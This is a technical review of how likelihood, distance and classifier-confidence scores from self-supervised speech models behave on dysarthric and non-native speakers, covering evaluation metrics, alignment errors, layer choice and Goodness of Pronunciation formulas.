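# Likelihood and Distance Scores for Unfamiliar Speakers: When Uncertainty Estimates from Pretrained Speech Models Can Be Trusted

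## What an uncertainty score must do when the speakers change

Speech models process recorded speech to produce outputs such as transcripts or pronunciation grades. They are trained on recordings of particular people, often healthy adults speaking their first language, and then used with children, language learners, and people whose illness affects their speech. An uncertainty score is a number computed alongside a model's output to indicate how far to trust that output or how unusual the speech is. Several of the many available scores come from image classification, and it is unclear whether they still work when the speakers change.

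Dysarthria is a motor speech disorder caused by weakness or poor control of the speech muscles. Consonants blur, vowels shift, and the voice may become nasal and the rhythm uneven. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial recognisers on 732 utterances from the eight dysarthric speakers in TORGO, a public collection of recordings. It measured word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the reference transcript. The paper cites a rate below 5% for typical speech. For the two speakers TORGO labels mild, the leading systems had error rates of only 1 to 2%. For the four labelled severe, the best system's rate was 51.8%, and the average across systems ranged from 49.3% to 77.5% depending on the speaker. Eight people are too few to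 say much about dysarthria in general, but these results show that detecting the disorder is not enough to predict recognition errors. A warning that the speaker has dysarthria would have been correct for all eight, but for the two mild speakers it would have cast doubt on nearly perfect transcripts from the leading systems.

### Phonemes, features and population shift

A phoneme is a unit of sound that distinguishes words, as /t/ and /d/ distinguish "tip" from "dip". One phoneme covers several physical sounds, which linguists call allophones. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment*, give four for English /t/: a stop with a puff of air in "tap", a stop without one in "stop", a quick flap in "butter" and a catch in the throat in "kitten". Because a healthy /t/ forms several separate clusters, a score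 that treats one of them as the norm will flag people who have nothing wrong with their speech.

Most of these scores are computed from features, which are vectors that represent a stretch of speech. The features usually come from a self-supervised speech model, such as HuBERT, WavLM or XLS-R, a network that learns from unlabelled audio by filling in masked stretches from the sound around them. Muller, Ortiz Barrañón and Roberts (2026), in *Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis*, used a version of HuBERT pretrained on 960 hours of English, which outputs a vector of 768 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of sound. They averaged these vectors over the duration of each phoneme, so each spoken phoneme became one point in a 768-dimensional space where similar sounds lie close together.

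Muller and colleagues then compared nasal consonants (m, n, ng) with oral stops such as p and d. They measured the separation with d′, the gap between two groups' averages relative to their spread. For one healthy TORGO speaker, d′ was 4.2, and the two classes formed tight, separate clusters. For a speaker with severe dysarthria, d′ was 1.1, and the clusters overlapped. They note that some of this overlap may be an artefact, because software that marks where phonemes start and end makes more mistakes on severely dysarthric speech. Still, the disorder showed up in the network's features even though they never adjusted the network to dysarthric speech.

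A population shift is a difference in kind between the speakers a model or score was fitted on (for a score, the reference speakers) and those it is used on (the target speakers). Noise changes the recording and can affect even the most familiar speaker, while a new topic changes the words. A population shift remains even when the room is quiet and the sentences are familiar. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a test suite for voice systems, separates these factors by dividing its recognition tests into accents, background audio, emotions and conversation. Many datasets separate them less well. If all the dysarthric recordings come from a clinic and all the healthy ones from a studio, a detector can appear excellent by responding to differences between the rooms.

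An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unlike the reference data an input is and flags it if the score is above a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, where the input looks different but the right label is unchanged, from semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class that the model has no label for. Dysarthric speech is mostly covariate shift, because a speaker whose /t/ is distorted still means to say /t/. A sound so distorted that no listener could assign it to any phoneme is closer to semantic shift.

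### Posterior and likelihood

Two quantities look alike on paper and behave very differently when the speaker changes. The posterior, p(phoneme | sound), is the probability of a phoneme given the sound, and over all phonemes it sums to one. The likelihood, p(sound | phoneme), is the density that a model of the reference speakers' version of that phoneme assigns to this particular sound. Bayes' rule connects them, with q running over all the phonemes:

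$$p(\text{phoneme}\mid\text{sound})=\frac{p(\text{sound}\mid\text{phoneme})\;p(\text{phoneme})}{\sum_q p(\text{sound}\mid q)\;p(q)}$$

Suppose a language had only two phonemes, /s/ and /ʃ/ (the "sh" sound), equally common. A clear /s/ from a healthy speaker has density 0.2 under the /s/ model and 0.002 under the /ʃ/ model, so the posterior for /s/ is 0.2/0.202, or 99%. A badly slurred sound has density 0.0000000002 under the /s/ model and a hundredth of that under the /ʃ/ model. Both densities are a billion times lower than for the clear /s/, but the posterior for /s/ is still 99% because the division cancels the drop they share.

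The posterior can fall, and would be near 50% for a slurred sound midway between the two phonemes. But it only measures how well each phoneme fits relative to the others, so it doesn't show when all of them fit badly.

Neural classifiers have the same property. They produce a raw number, the logit, for each phoneme, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Adding ten to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Choi and colleagues consider this the flaw in using softmax on dysarthric speech, because softmax assumes that the segment is one of the phonemes as typical speakers produce them. Yeo, Choi and colleagues (2023) add in *Speech Intelligibility Assessment of Dysarthric Speech by using Goodness of Pronunciation* that neural networks often give probabilities close to 1.0 even for wrong answers, and that inputs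 far from the training data make the problem worse.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up an input can make a ReLU network almost certain of its prediction. ReLU units pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, so a network built from them divides the input space into finitely many regions and applies a linear formula in each. An input multiplied by a larger and larger factor eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, each logit changes at its own constant rate as the factor increases, so the gap between the largest logit and the runner-up grows without limit and the top probability tends to 1. Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence that divides all the logits by a constant, does not help, because the gap eventually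 outgrows any constant.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound and, as a mild condition, that no two classes have the same slope in that outer region. Hein and colleagues note that images do not meet the first requirement. Recorded audio does not meet it either, and WavLM and related models are not piecewise linear. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) calls the theorem's picture misleading for deep networks, because a hugely magnified input is an odd model of an unfamiliar one and because deep networks can filter out much of what is irrelevant to their task before the softmax. The theorem therefore establishes that extreme confidence far from the data is possible, but whether a dysarthric /s/ receives such confidence has to be tested.

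The likelihood avoids the division and so avoids this failure, but it doesn't directly measure whether a sound comes from another population either, because a rare but healthy sound also has a low density. Li and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The odds that a sound comes from another population depend on its density under that population divided by its density under the reference population, and a model of healthy speech supplies only the denominator.

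### Three questions that can have different answers

Someone might use an uncertainty score to judge at least three things: whether a speaker belongs to another population, whether a sound is atypical, and whether the model's output is wrong. These are easy to confuse because the answers often agree, but they differ in the following cases.

The two mild TORGO speakers belong to a different population, yet the recognisers transcribed them almost without error. Speakers from a different population may also produce ordinary sounds. Yeo and colleagues scored Korean phonemes from healthy speakers and from dysarthric speakers at four levels of severity. The scores for /i/ differed markedly between levels, but those for /m/ had much the same distribution at every level, including healthy. So a person with severe dysarthria may produce an ordinary /m/, at least as far as that score can detect. The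 reverse happens when a healthy speaker talks through a yawn. The population is familiar but the sound is strange, and the transcript may well be correct. And when a healthy speaker clearly pronounces "there" and the recogniser writes "their", the transcript is wrong although neither the speaker nor the sound is unusual.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object that researchers on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in image classification commonly say they want to catch a classifier's mistakes, but then test whether their score separates one dataset from another. Their example is a classifier that tells apes from bears and is shown a breed of ape absent from its training data. People can disagree about whether that picture is an "outlier", but the classifier's label can be checked. In their large comparison, which scored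 methods on the classifier's actual failures, the plain maximum softmax probability performed best overall.

That result looks like an embarrassment for the argument of the previous section. It isn't, if one keeps the questions apart. A posterior measures how clearly one label beats the others, which bears directly on whether the chosen label is wrong and only loosely on where the speaker comes from. (The comparison used images, though, and a softmax that does well there could still do badly on dysarthric speech.)

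Distances between features can also fail to show that a speaker comes from an unfamiliar population. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and a standard distance score separated dogs from the familiar classes barely better than chance. Training had not rewarded features that distinguish dogs from cats. Likewise, training a phoneme classifier does not reward features that distinguish a healthy /s/ from a dysarthric one, and a good recogniser should ignore the difference. Self-supervised features should suffer less because their pretraining uses no phoneme labels, but scale does not eliminate the problem. On a hard test set, Li and colleagues still found over 5% error in a very large self-supervised image model that no feature-based score could remove.

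To a network trained on only a handful of speakers, any new speaker may also count as "another population". *Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-Speaker Dysarthria Detection During Awake Craniotomy* (2026) warns that the layers of a speech model that encode intelligibility also encode who is speaking, so a detector may learn to distinguish speakers rather than conditions. It cites a system that reached 97.4% accuracy on UA-Speech, another dataset of dysarthric speech, when the same speakers appeared in training and test, but 53.9% when the test speakers were new.

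What an uncertainty score should measure depends on its use. A clinician following a patient's decline needs a measure of how atypical the sounds are, while a dictation program needs a score that detects wrong transcripts. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) describes the right target for dictation, which is to accept correct outputs even under covariate shift and reject wrong ones whatever their cause. By that standard, flagging every utterance from the two mild TORGO speakers would be a mistake, even if the flag accurately reflected their diagnosis.

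### Measuring whether a score works

In the definitions below, a higher score means less familiar speech. Likelihoods and probabilities are higher for more familiar speech, so they need a minus sign.

AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random atypical item above a random typical one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. The false-positive rate at 95% detection is the share of typical items flagged when the threshold is set to flag 95% of atypical items. Some papers instead set the threshold by the share of typical items that pass, which gives a figure that is not interchangeable with this one. For example, the "FPR@95" of Li and colleagues is the share of unfamiliar items that pass when the threshold is set to pass 95% of familiar items.

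Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the speakers, here one by score and one by a human rating of severity. A pair of speakers is concordant if the speaker with the higher severity also has the higher score, and discordant if the order is reversed. Without ties, tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, so it runs from −1 to 1.

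AUROC and tau can disagree completely. Suppose three healthy speakers and three dysarthric speakers of rising severity receive these scores:

| Speaker | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Healthy 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Healthy 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Dysarthric, mild | 1 | 12 |
| Dysarthric, moderate | 2 | 11 |
| Dysarthric, severe | 3 | 10 |
| **Tau with severity (dysarthric speakers)** | **1** | **−1** |
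| **AUROC (dysarthric against healthy)** | **0.5** | **1** |

Score A ranks dysarthric speakers perfectly by severity but is no better than chance at telling who has dysarthria. Of the nine healthy–dysarthric pairs, the dysarthric speaker scores higher in three, lower in three and the same in three, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. A threshold low enough to catch all three dysarthric speakers is 1, which also flags every healthy speaker. Score B separates the two groups without error but ranks severity in reverse order.

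This concern applies to published results. Choi and colleagues fitted their scores to healthy speakers and, for the dysarthric collections, tested them on dysarthric speakers only. Their best tau on TORGO, 0.713, is good evidence that the score follows severity, but it is compatible with almost any AUROC against healthy speakers. They also report tau as an absolute value, so a score that ranked severity backwards, like Score B, would look as good as one that ranked it correctly. Yeo and colleagues keep the sign, but they assign healthy speakers a severity of zero and include healthy utterances in the Korean experiment, so their coefficient there appears to mix the separation of groups with the ranking of severity. If the healthy speakers in the table are included in this way, tie-corrected tau is about 0.25 for Score A and 0.45 for Score B, even though Score B ranks the severities backwards.

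A high AUROC does not show that a score describes healthy speech well. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A likelihood model centred on 0 fits the familiar data exactly and has an AUROC of about 0.86. Moving the model's centre far to the left, where it no longer fits the data, raises the AUROC to about 0.92. This happens because the displaced model scores points as more unfamiliar the further right they are, and the unfamiliar data are on the right. If they were on the left, the same move would push the AUROC below chance.

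Calibration is a separate property, and it applies only to scores meant to be probabilities. A recogniser's confidence is calibrated if about 80% of the words that it marks with 80% confidence are correct. A score can rank words well without being calibrated, because squaring every probability keeps the order, and so the AUROC, the same but turns 80% into 64%. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) reports research suggesting that confidence becomes less reliable as recognition accuracy falls, which would be a problem for the severe TORGO speakers. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) describes something similar under noise, where some errors have low confidence and are easy to reject, while others have high confidence. Noise is not a change of speakers, so this result only gives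 reason to suspect the same problem with unfamiliar speakers.

### The four families of score

Choi and colleagues compared scores from four families on the same features. Classifier-confidence scores use a phoneme classifier's probabilities or logits, where weak support for the intended phoneme indicates a problem. Likelihood scores use a density model fitted to the reference speakers' features, such as a mixture of Gaussians for each phoneme, and a sound counts as stranger the lower its density. Nearest-neighbour scores use the reference features directly and measure how far a new sound is from the closest of them. One-class support-vector machines learn a boundary around the reference features and score a sound by which side it falls on and how far it is from the boundary.

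## Choosing reference speakers and cutting speech into comparable units

All four families compare new speech with the reference speakers' speech, and most do so one phoneme at a time. To score an utterance, someone has to pick those speakers, mark where each phoneme starts and ends, choose a layer of the speech model, turn each phoneme into one vector, and combine the phoneme scores. A mistake at any of these steps can make ordinary speech look unusual.

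### Whose speech counts as familiar

Choi and colleagues ran their comparison on five public datasets. They used single words from UASpeech and sentences from the other four.

| Dataset | Language and speakers | Reference data | Test data | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UASpeech | English; 11 healthy, 14 dysarthric | 6,589 recordings of the healthy speakers | 8,370 recordings of the dysarthric speakers | Intelligibility of each speaker, four levels |
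| TORGO | English; 7 healthy, 8 dysarthric | 156 recordings of the healthy speakers | 413 recordings of the dysarthric speakers | Severity for each speaker, three levels |
| SSNCE | Tamil; 10 healthy, 20 dysarthric | 2,600 recordings of the healthy speakers | 5,200 recordings of the dysarthric speakers | Severity for each speaker, three levels |
| speechocean762 | English; 250 Mandarin-speaking children and adults | Sentences with a score of 9 or 10 | All other sentences | Pronunciation of each sentence, 0 to 10 |
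| L2-ARCTIC | English; 24 speakers with six first languages | Training part of the existing split, without mispronounced utterances | Test part of the existing split | Each phoneme correct or mispronounced |

In the three dysarthric sets, the reference and test speakers come from different populations. In speechocean762 and L2-ARCTIC, every speaker is a non-native speaker of English, and the reference is good pronunciation by learners. The speechocean762 data is split by sentence, so a learner's best sentences can be part of the reference for that learner's worst. A score that does well on these two sets can pick out poor pronunciation within a population, which is useful for language teaching but is weak evidence about population shift. Choi and colleagues suspect that likelihood scores had less of an advantage on these sets because the reference and test data differ less.

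The dysarthric sets have labels only for speakers, so Choi and colleagues gave each recording its speaker's label. TORGO's 413 test sentences therefore have only eight separate judgements of severity, and a tau computed over all 413 sentences looks far more precise than it is. Yeo, Liss and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Dysarthric Speech Assessment Using Universal Phone Recognition*, avoid this by computing one value per speaker and resampling whole speakers to see how much their results vary.

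A more serious problem is that no healthy speakers are left for testing, so an unusual score for a dysarthric speaker could come from the disorder or just from a new voice. The ranking of dysarthric speakers by severity is less affected because all of them are equally new, though with only eight speakers, the most severe cases could have the most unusual voices by chance. But if AUROC is computed by comparing dysarthric speakers with the same healthy speakers used for fitting, a detector could score well just by separating new voices from familiar ones.

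The remedy is to fit the score on ten of UASpeech's healthy speakers, score the eleventh, and repeat until each has been held out once. If these unfamiliar healthy speakers score about as low as the mildly dysarthric ones, the score has been measuring how unfamiliar a speaker is. A later section covers how many held-out speakers a threshold requires.

Recording conditions can make a score misleading in the same way. Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, estimated the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the power of the speech relative to the background noise. In UASpeech it averaged 3.7 decibels for healthy speakers and −7.6 for dysarthric speakers, where a negative value means the noise is stronger than the speech. The TORGO averages were 2.1 and −4.0. They then trained dysarthria classifiers on only the stretches without speech. A support-vector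 classifier with simple spectral features classified every UASpeech speaker correctly from these pauses, compared with 81.0% from the speech. On TORGO, a neural network reached 100% from the pauses and 71.1% from the speech. Some speech may have leaked into the pauses, because the researchers located them by automatic alignment, but leakage can hardly explain why the pauses worked better than the speech.

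Features from wav2vec 2.0, an earlier self-supervised model, seemed less affected. When Schu and colleagues left that model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top, accuracy from the UASpeech pauses was 58.3%, and they take this as a sign that the features resist noise. This is weak evidence, because accuracy from the speech was only 54.8%, and calling everyone dysarthric would have been right for 15 of their 28 speakers, or 53.6%. The classifier had learned almost nothing from the speech, so its low accuracy on the pauses can't show that the features are unaffected by the recording room. Users of these corpora can test for this more directly by fitting the score to the healthy speakers' pauses and seeing whether it still separates the groups.

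### Finding the phonemes

Forced alignment marks where each expected phoneme starts and ends in a recording. An aligner looks up the transcript's words in a pronunciation dictionary to get the sequence of expected phonemes. An acoustic model, usually trained on typical adult speech, then scores how well each phoneme fits each short frame of sound, and a search picks the boundaries that give the whole sequence the highest total score.

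The aligner has to assign a stretch of audio to every expected phoneme, including any that the speaker left out. This matters in dysarthria. When Yeo, Liss and colleagues ran an automatic phone recogniser on dysarthric speech in four languages, 6 to 14% of expected phonemes were missing from its output at the lowest severity levels and 20 to 61% at the highest. The speakers did produce some of these phonemes, and the recogniser missed them. But a phoneme that the speaker dropped has no correct boundaries, so its score will be computed from part of a neighbouring sound.

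A misplaced boundary can similarly distort the score of a phoneme that the speaker pronounced correctly. Suppose a healthy /t/ lasts 60 milliseconds and the aligner places both of its boundaries 53 milliseconds too late. The middle of the marked interval is then 23 milliseconds into the next sound, perhaps a vowel. A model of healthy /t/ assigns that sound a very low density, so the /t/ scores as badly distorted. With the same error in a 150-millisecond vowel, the middle of the interval would still be inside the vowel.

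The 53-millisecond figure comes from *The Impact of Forced-Alignment Errors on Automatic Pronunciation Evaluation* (Mathad, Mahr and colleagues, 2021), which compared automatic boundaries with hand-corrected ones for 42 typically developing children aged 3 to 6 and 60 children with cleft palate aged 5 to 7. The mean error was 34.4 milliseconds for the typically developing children and 53.4 for those with cleft palate. The standard deviations were 39.7 and 99.5, so the cleft palate group must include some very large errors. The gap between the groups was widest for nasals (30.8 against 59.6) and for approximants such as /w/ and /l/ (30.8 against 61.9), and narrowest for stops such as /t/ (36.8 against 42.2).

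Mathad and colleagues then measured how much these boundary errors affected the pronunciation score. They used Goodness of Pronunciation (GoP), a family of scores for how well a segment fits the phoneme the speaker was meant to say, and computed it with both the automatic and the hand-corrected boundaries. The phoneme posteriors stayed the same, so any difference came from the boundaries. After averaging by child, the scores from hand-corrected boundaries explained 98.7% of the variance in the scores from automatic boundaries for typical children and 95.8% for children with cleft palate. Adding the size of the boundary error to the model raised each figure by only about 0.1 percentage points.

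Agreement was weakest for nasals in children with cleft palate, where the hand-aligned scores accounted for 72.8%. Mathad and colleagues reason that a cleft palate hardly distorts nasals, so a low score for one is more likely to come from bad alignment than from bad articulation. Boundary errors would then do the most harm where the speech is normal, by causing false alarms. The evidence for this is modest, though, because adding boundary error to the model for those nasals raised the figure only to 74.5%.

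Kadambi, Mahr and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Alignment Error Affect Automated Pronunciation Scoring in Children's Speech?*, found that alignment error moderately affected the scores of individual phonemes from 42 typically developing children. The error could also raise a score, because an interval that is too short leaves out the edges, where a phoneme blends into its neighbours, and the cleaner middle scores better. When they averaged over each child's speech, scores from automatic and hand alignment were nearly the same.

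That is encouraging for comparing children with one another, but the conditions were favourable. None of the children had a speech disorder, and Kadambi and colleagues removed the 2.2% of phonemes with the most extreme misplacements so that each automatic interval overlapped the true one. Those are the errors that would label a vowel as /t/. They expect scores based on likelihood alone to get only modestly worse too, but they didn't test any.

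Averaging removes errors that affect all speakers equally, but in dysarthria, alignment errors increase with severity. Muller and colleagues, who used the popular Montreal Forced Aligner, argue that their measure is still a valid proxy for severity because damaged articulation and alignment errors shift it in the same direction. Their argument reasonably justifies ranking speakers by severity, but it doesn't help a clinician who wants to know which sounds a patient distorts. It would also fail if the errors came from a noisy room.

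Yeo and colleagues suspected in 2023 that automatic alignment had the opposite effect on their English results and weakened the correlation with severity. Both effects are possible, because alignment errors strengthen the correlation if they lower scores steadily as severity rises and weaken it if they scatter the scores of severe speakers. Hand-corrected boundaries would be needed to tell which effect dominates in UASpeech. Choi and colleagues also used the Montreal aligner for UASpeech and did not check its output, whereas for TORGO they had corrections by two linguists.

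Published accuracy figures are of limited help in choosing an aligner because studies measure accuracy differently. The best aligner tested in *Performance of forced-alignment algorithms on children's speech* (Mahr, Berisha and colleagues, 2021) fell just short of human reliability, and according to Cai (2025) its class of aligners matched up to 89% of phonemes. *Automation of Language Sample Analysis* counted an interval as correct if it contained at least part of the right word, and reported 93.7% accuracy for healthy adults and 85.2% for people with cognitive impairment. Some evaluations match each boundary to the nearest one, regardless of which phoneme it belongs to. *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026* (2026) points out that this inflates the score of an aligner that leaves gaps between phonemes, because the gaps create up to twice as many boundaries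 to match.

It is possible to avoid committing to boundaries at all. The score that Cao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Segmentation-Free Goodness of Pronunciation*, propose compares two probabilities for the whole utterance:

$$\text{score}=\log\frac{p(\text{sounds before},\ \text{target phoneme},\ \text{sounds after}\mid\text{recording})}{p(\text{sounds before},\ \text{anything},\ \text{sounds after}\mid\text{recording})}$$

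Both probabilities sum over every possible position of the target. The score is low when another sound, or no sound, fits the gap much better than the target does. Cao and colleagues also tried the simpler fix of taking the boundaries from the same network that computes the score.

They tested these on recordings of children aged 6 to 11, measuring AUROC for detecting mispronounced phonemes. For a network trained to label each frame, AUROC was 0.860 with an external aligner, 0.885 with the network's own boundaries and 0.870 without boundaries. AUROC rose more for a network trained with connectionist temporal classification, which teaches the order of the phonemes but not their timing. It was 0.824 with the external aligner, 0.909 with the network's own boundaries and 0.914 without boundaries. Such a network often signals a phoneme in a single frame that may not coincide with the sound, so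 part of what looks like alignment error can be a mismatch between the aligner and the scoring network. However, the boundary-free score is still a ratio of posteriors. A likelihood or distance score needs a vector for each phoneme, which requires knowing roughly where the phoneme is.

### Choosing a layer

Choi and colleagues used two speech models, WavLM-Large and XLS-R-300M. Each produces 25 candidate features for the same instant of sound. The first comes from an initial convolutional stage, which processes short stretches of the waveform, and the other 24 come from successive Transformer layers, which bring in more of the surrounding speech. The choice of layer can matter more than a fine adjustment to the score. WavLM's last layer was generally a decent choice and sometimes the best, but XLS-R's scores often dropped sharply in its last layer. On TORGO, the best layers were layer 6 of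 WavLM and layer 19 of XLS-R.

Information about neighbouring sounds seems to improve pronunciation scores up to a point. For healthy TORGO speech, Choi and colleagues grouped the vectors of each phoneme into 32 clusters and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much information a vector's cluster carried about the neighbouring sounds. Pronunciation scores improved across layers as this measure rose to about 0.72, then levelled off. The researchers suspect that the extra information in layers above that value concerns wider surroundings, such as the whole word, and has little to do with how the speaker pronounced the phoneme.

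For WavLM and XLS-R, they report the strongest correlation with severity across all 25 layers. Picking the best of 25 noisy results makes the reported figure somewhat too high, especially with eight speakers. This bias should affect competing scores on the same model about equally, so it matters less for comparing scores than for predicting how well one will work on new patients. Users without labelled patients can't choose a layer this way. For them, WavLM's last layer is a sensible default, but XLS-R's is risky.

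### From frames to one number

A phoneme usually covers several frames, but most of the scores need a single vector. Choi and colleagues used the vector at the centre of each segment because boundary errors affect an average more. If the 60-millisecond /t/ from the earlier example covers three frames and the aligner is one frame late, one-third of the average comes from the vowel, but the centre frame still belongs to the /t/. With an error of 53 milliseconds, neither method helps.

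The centre frame may poorly represent a sound that changes, such as the vowel in "my". In the 2023 study by Yeo and colleagues, the five English phonemes whose scores followed intelligibility most closely included two such vowels, /aɪ/ and /aʊ/. They also included the consonant at the start of "judge", which begins as a stop and ends as a fricative. Transformer layers reduce the problem because the vector for one frame also reflects the frames around it. Choi and colleagues cite earlier findings that centre frames and averages hold similar amounts of phonetic information.

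The last step turns phoneme scores into a score for the utterance. Choi and colleagues take the plain mean over its N phonemes, where p is the expected phoneme and s the segment of sound:

$$\text{score(utterance)}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{score}(p_i,s_i)$$

A misaligned segment affects the single words of UASpeech more than the sentences of the other datasets, because it has a weight of a quarter in a four-phoneme word but only a fortieth in a forty-phoneme sentence.

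The mean also depends on what the person said. If healthy speakers' /i/ has an average log density of −100 and their /h/ one of −130, an utterance with more /h/ scores lower even when the speaker is healthy. Every SSNCE speaker read the same 260 sentences, so this doesn't distort the ranking there, but it can in conversation, where people say different things. The usual fix is to standardise each phoneme's scores before averaging, by subtracting the reference speakers' mean for that phoneme and dividing by their standard deviation.

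Equal weights also ignore that some phonemes indicate severity better than others. Choi and colleagues learned a weight for each phoneme from the severity ratings, using five-fold cross-validation. The correlations improved on all four datasets, but only slightly, and the largest weight was at most 1.5 times the smallest. They found no consistent pattern in which phonemes mattered, so weights learned on one corpus may not carry over to another.

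### One basic score in two studies

Together, these choices can make a large difference. The most basic GoP score is the log posterior of the expected phoneme. It is called GMM-GoP, after the Gaussian mixture models used in its early versions, although neither study below used a mixture to compute it. The two studies have two researchers in common but report very different results for UASpeech.

| | Yeo and colleagues, 2023 | Choi and colleagues, 2025 |
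|---|---|---|
| Tau with severity on UASpeech | −0.205 | 0.552 (XLS-R), 0.568 (WavLM), sign removed |
| Speakers used to train the phoneme classifier | Over 11,000 speakers of six languages (Common Phone) and 24 non-native speakers of English (L2-ARCTIC) | The healthy speakers of UASpeech |
| Features | Convolutional stage of XLS-R | Best of 25 layers |
| Score for a segment | Mean of the log posteriors of all frames | Log posterior from the centre frame |
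| UASpeech speakers | 15 dysarthric, 13 healthy | 14 dysarthric for testing, 11 healthy as reference |

The choice of reference speakers may explain some of the improvement from 2023 to 2025. The 2025 classifier was trained on people who read the same kind of material for the same corpus. The 2023 classifier was trained on other recordings in several languages, so UASpeech would have been somewhat unfamiliar to it whoever was speaking. The features, the pooling and the set of speakers also changed, and the 2025 figures benefit from choosing the layer by its result. No one has varied these factors one at a time, so the size of each effect is unknown.

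Alignment alone does not make a low tau inevitable on UASpeech, since both studies used the Montreal aligner there. Tied severity labels also explain little. If all speakers contribute equally, a perfect ranking would still have a tie-corrected tau of about 0.84 to 0.86 with either study's speakers.

SSNCE gives a slightly cleaner comparison, because both studies used the same 20 dysarthric and 10 healthy speakers and the boundaries supplied with the dataset. The same score's tau still rose in magnitude, from 0.357 to between 0.542 and 0.547. The newer set-up did not improve every score, however. Using the raw logit of the expected phoneme instead of its log posterior gave 0.579 in the 2023 study, and 0.544 and 0.547 in the 2025 study. Training one classifier on Common Phone and another on UASpeech's healthy speakers, with the same layer, pooling and test recordings for both, would isolate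 the effect of the reference speakers.

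## Scores from a phoneme classifier: probability, entropy, margin and logit

A trained phoneme classifier can provide several scores, including the log posterior and the raw logit. Yeo and colleagues compared seven ways of turning a segment's logits into a single score for the expected phoneme. All seven used the same classifier outputs, so differences in the results come from the formulas.

### Seven formulas

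Below, $p$ is the expected phoneme and $q$ is any phoneme. $P_f$ and $L_f$ are the probability and the logit in frame $f$, $n$ is the number of frames in the segment, and a bar marks an average over those frames. NN-GoP and DNN-GoP, like GMM-GoP, are named after the kinds of model that early versions used.

| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GMM-GoP | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_f \log P_f(p)$ | Log posterior of the expected phoneme |
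| NN-GoP | $\log \bar P(p)-\max_q \log \bar P(q)$ | How far the expected phoneme falls short of the most probable one |
| DNN-GoP | $\bar P(p)\,/\,P(p)$ | Probability of the expected phoneme relative to its share of the training data, $P(p)$ |
| Entropy | $-\sum_q \bar P(q)\log \bar P(q)$ | How widely the probability spreads over all phonemes |
| Margin | $\bar P(p)-\max_{q\neq p}\bar P(q)$ | Lead over the strongest competitor, in probability |
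| MaxLogit | $\bar L(p)$ | Raw support for the expected phoneme |
| LogitMargin | $\bar L(p)-\max_{q\neq p}\bar L(q)$ | Lead over the strongest competitor, in logits |

GMM-GoP averages logarithms, so one bad frame can greatly lower the score of a whole segment. If the expected phoneme has probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001 in three frames, GMM-GoP is −2.37, the same as for a steady probability of 0.09. Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm gives −0.51, which corresponds to a steady 0.60. A misplaced boundary that includes one frame of the next sound therefore lowers GMM-GoP more than it lowers the logarithm of the average probability.

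NN-GoP is zero whenever the expected phoneme has the highest probability, so a perfect /s/ and an /s/ that is only slightly more probable than /ʃ/ get the same score. DNN-GoP is meant to stop the classifier from favouring phonemes that were common in training, but it lets rare phonemes dominate the average for an utterance, because a phoneme that makes up 1% of the training data can score up to 100, while one that makes up 10% can score only up to 10.

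Entropy is the only one of the seven scores that ignores which phoneme the speaker was meant to say. A learner who says a clear /s/ at the start of "think" will get a low entropy, so the score misses the error. MaxLogit in this version is the average logit of the expected phoneme and, despite its name, takes no maximum.

### What softmax discards

Suppose a classifier distinguishes three phonemes, all equally common in its training data, and the speaker was meant to say the first. The table gives scores for three sounds, each lasting one frame, calculated with natural logarithms.

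| | Sound A | Sound B | Sound C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | (2, 0, 0) | (8, 6, 6) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Probability of the expected phoneme | 0.787 | 0.787 | 0.107 |
| GMM-GoP | −0.24 | −0.24 | −2.24 |
| NN-GoP | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| DNN-GoP | 2.36 | 2.36 | 0.32 |
| Entropy | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Margin | 0.68 | 0.68 | −0.68 |
| MaxLogit | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| LogitMargin | 2 | 2 | −2 |

Sound B matched the expected phoneme far more strongly than sound A, with a logit of 8 against 2. It also matched the other two phonemes more strongly by the same amount, so softmax gives both sounds a probability of 0.787. MaxLogit is the only score in the table that tells them apart. (Sound C is a clear case of the wrong phoneme, and its entropy is the same as that of sound A.)

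Writing out the logarithm of the softmax probability shows what is lost:

$$\log P_f(p)=L_f(p)-\log\sum_q e^{L_f(q)}$$

The last term measures how strongly the sound matches all the phonemes taken together. It is 2.24 for sound A and 8.24 for sound B. GMM-GoP differs from MaxLogit only in subtracting this term.

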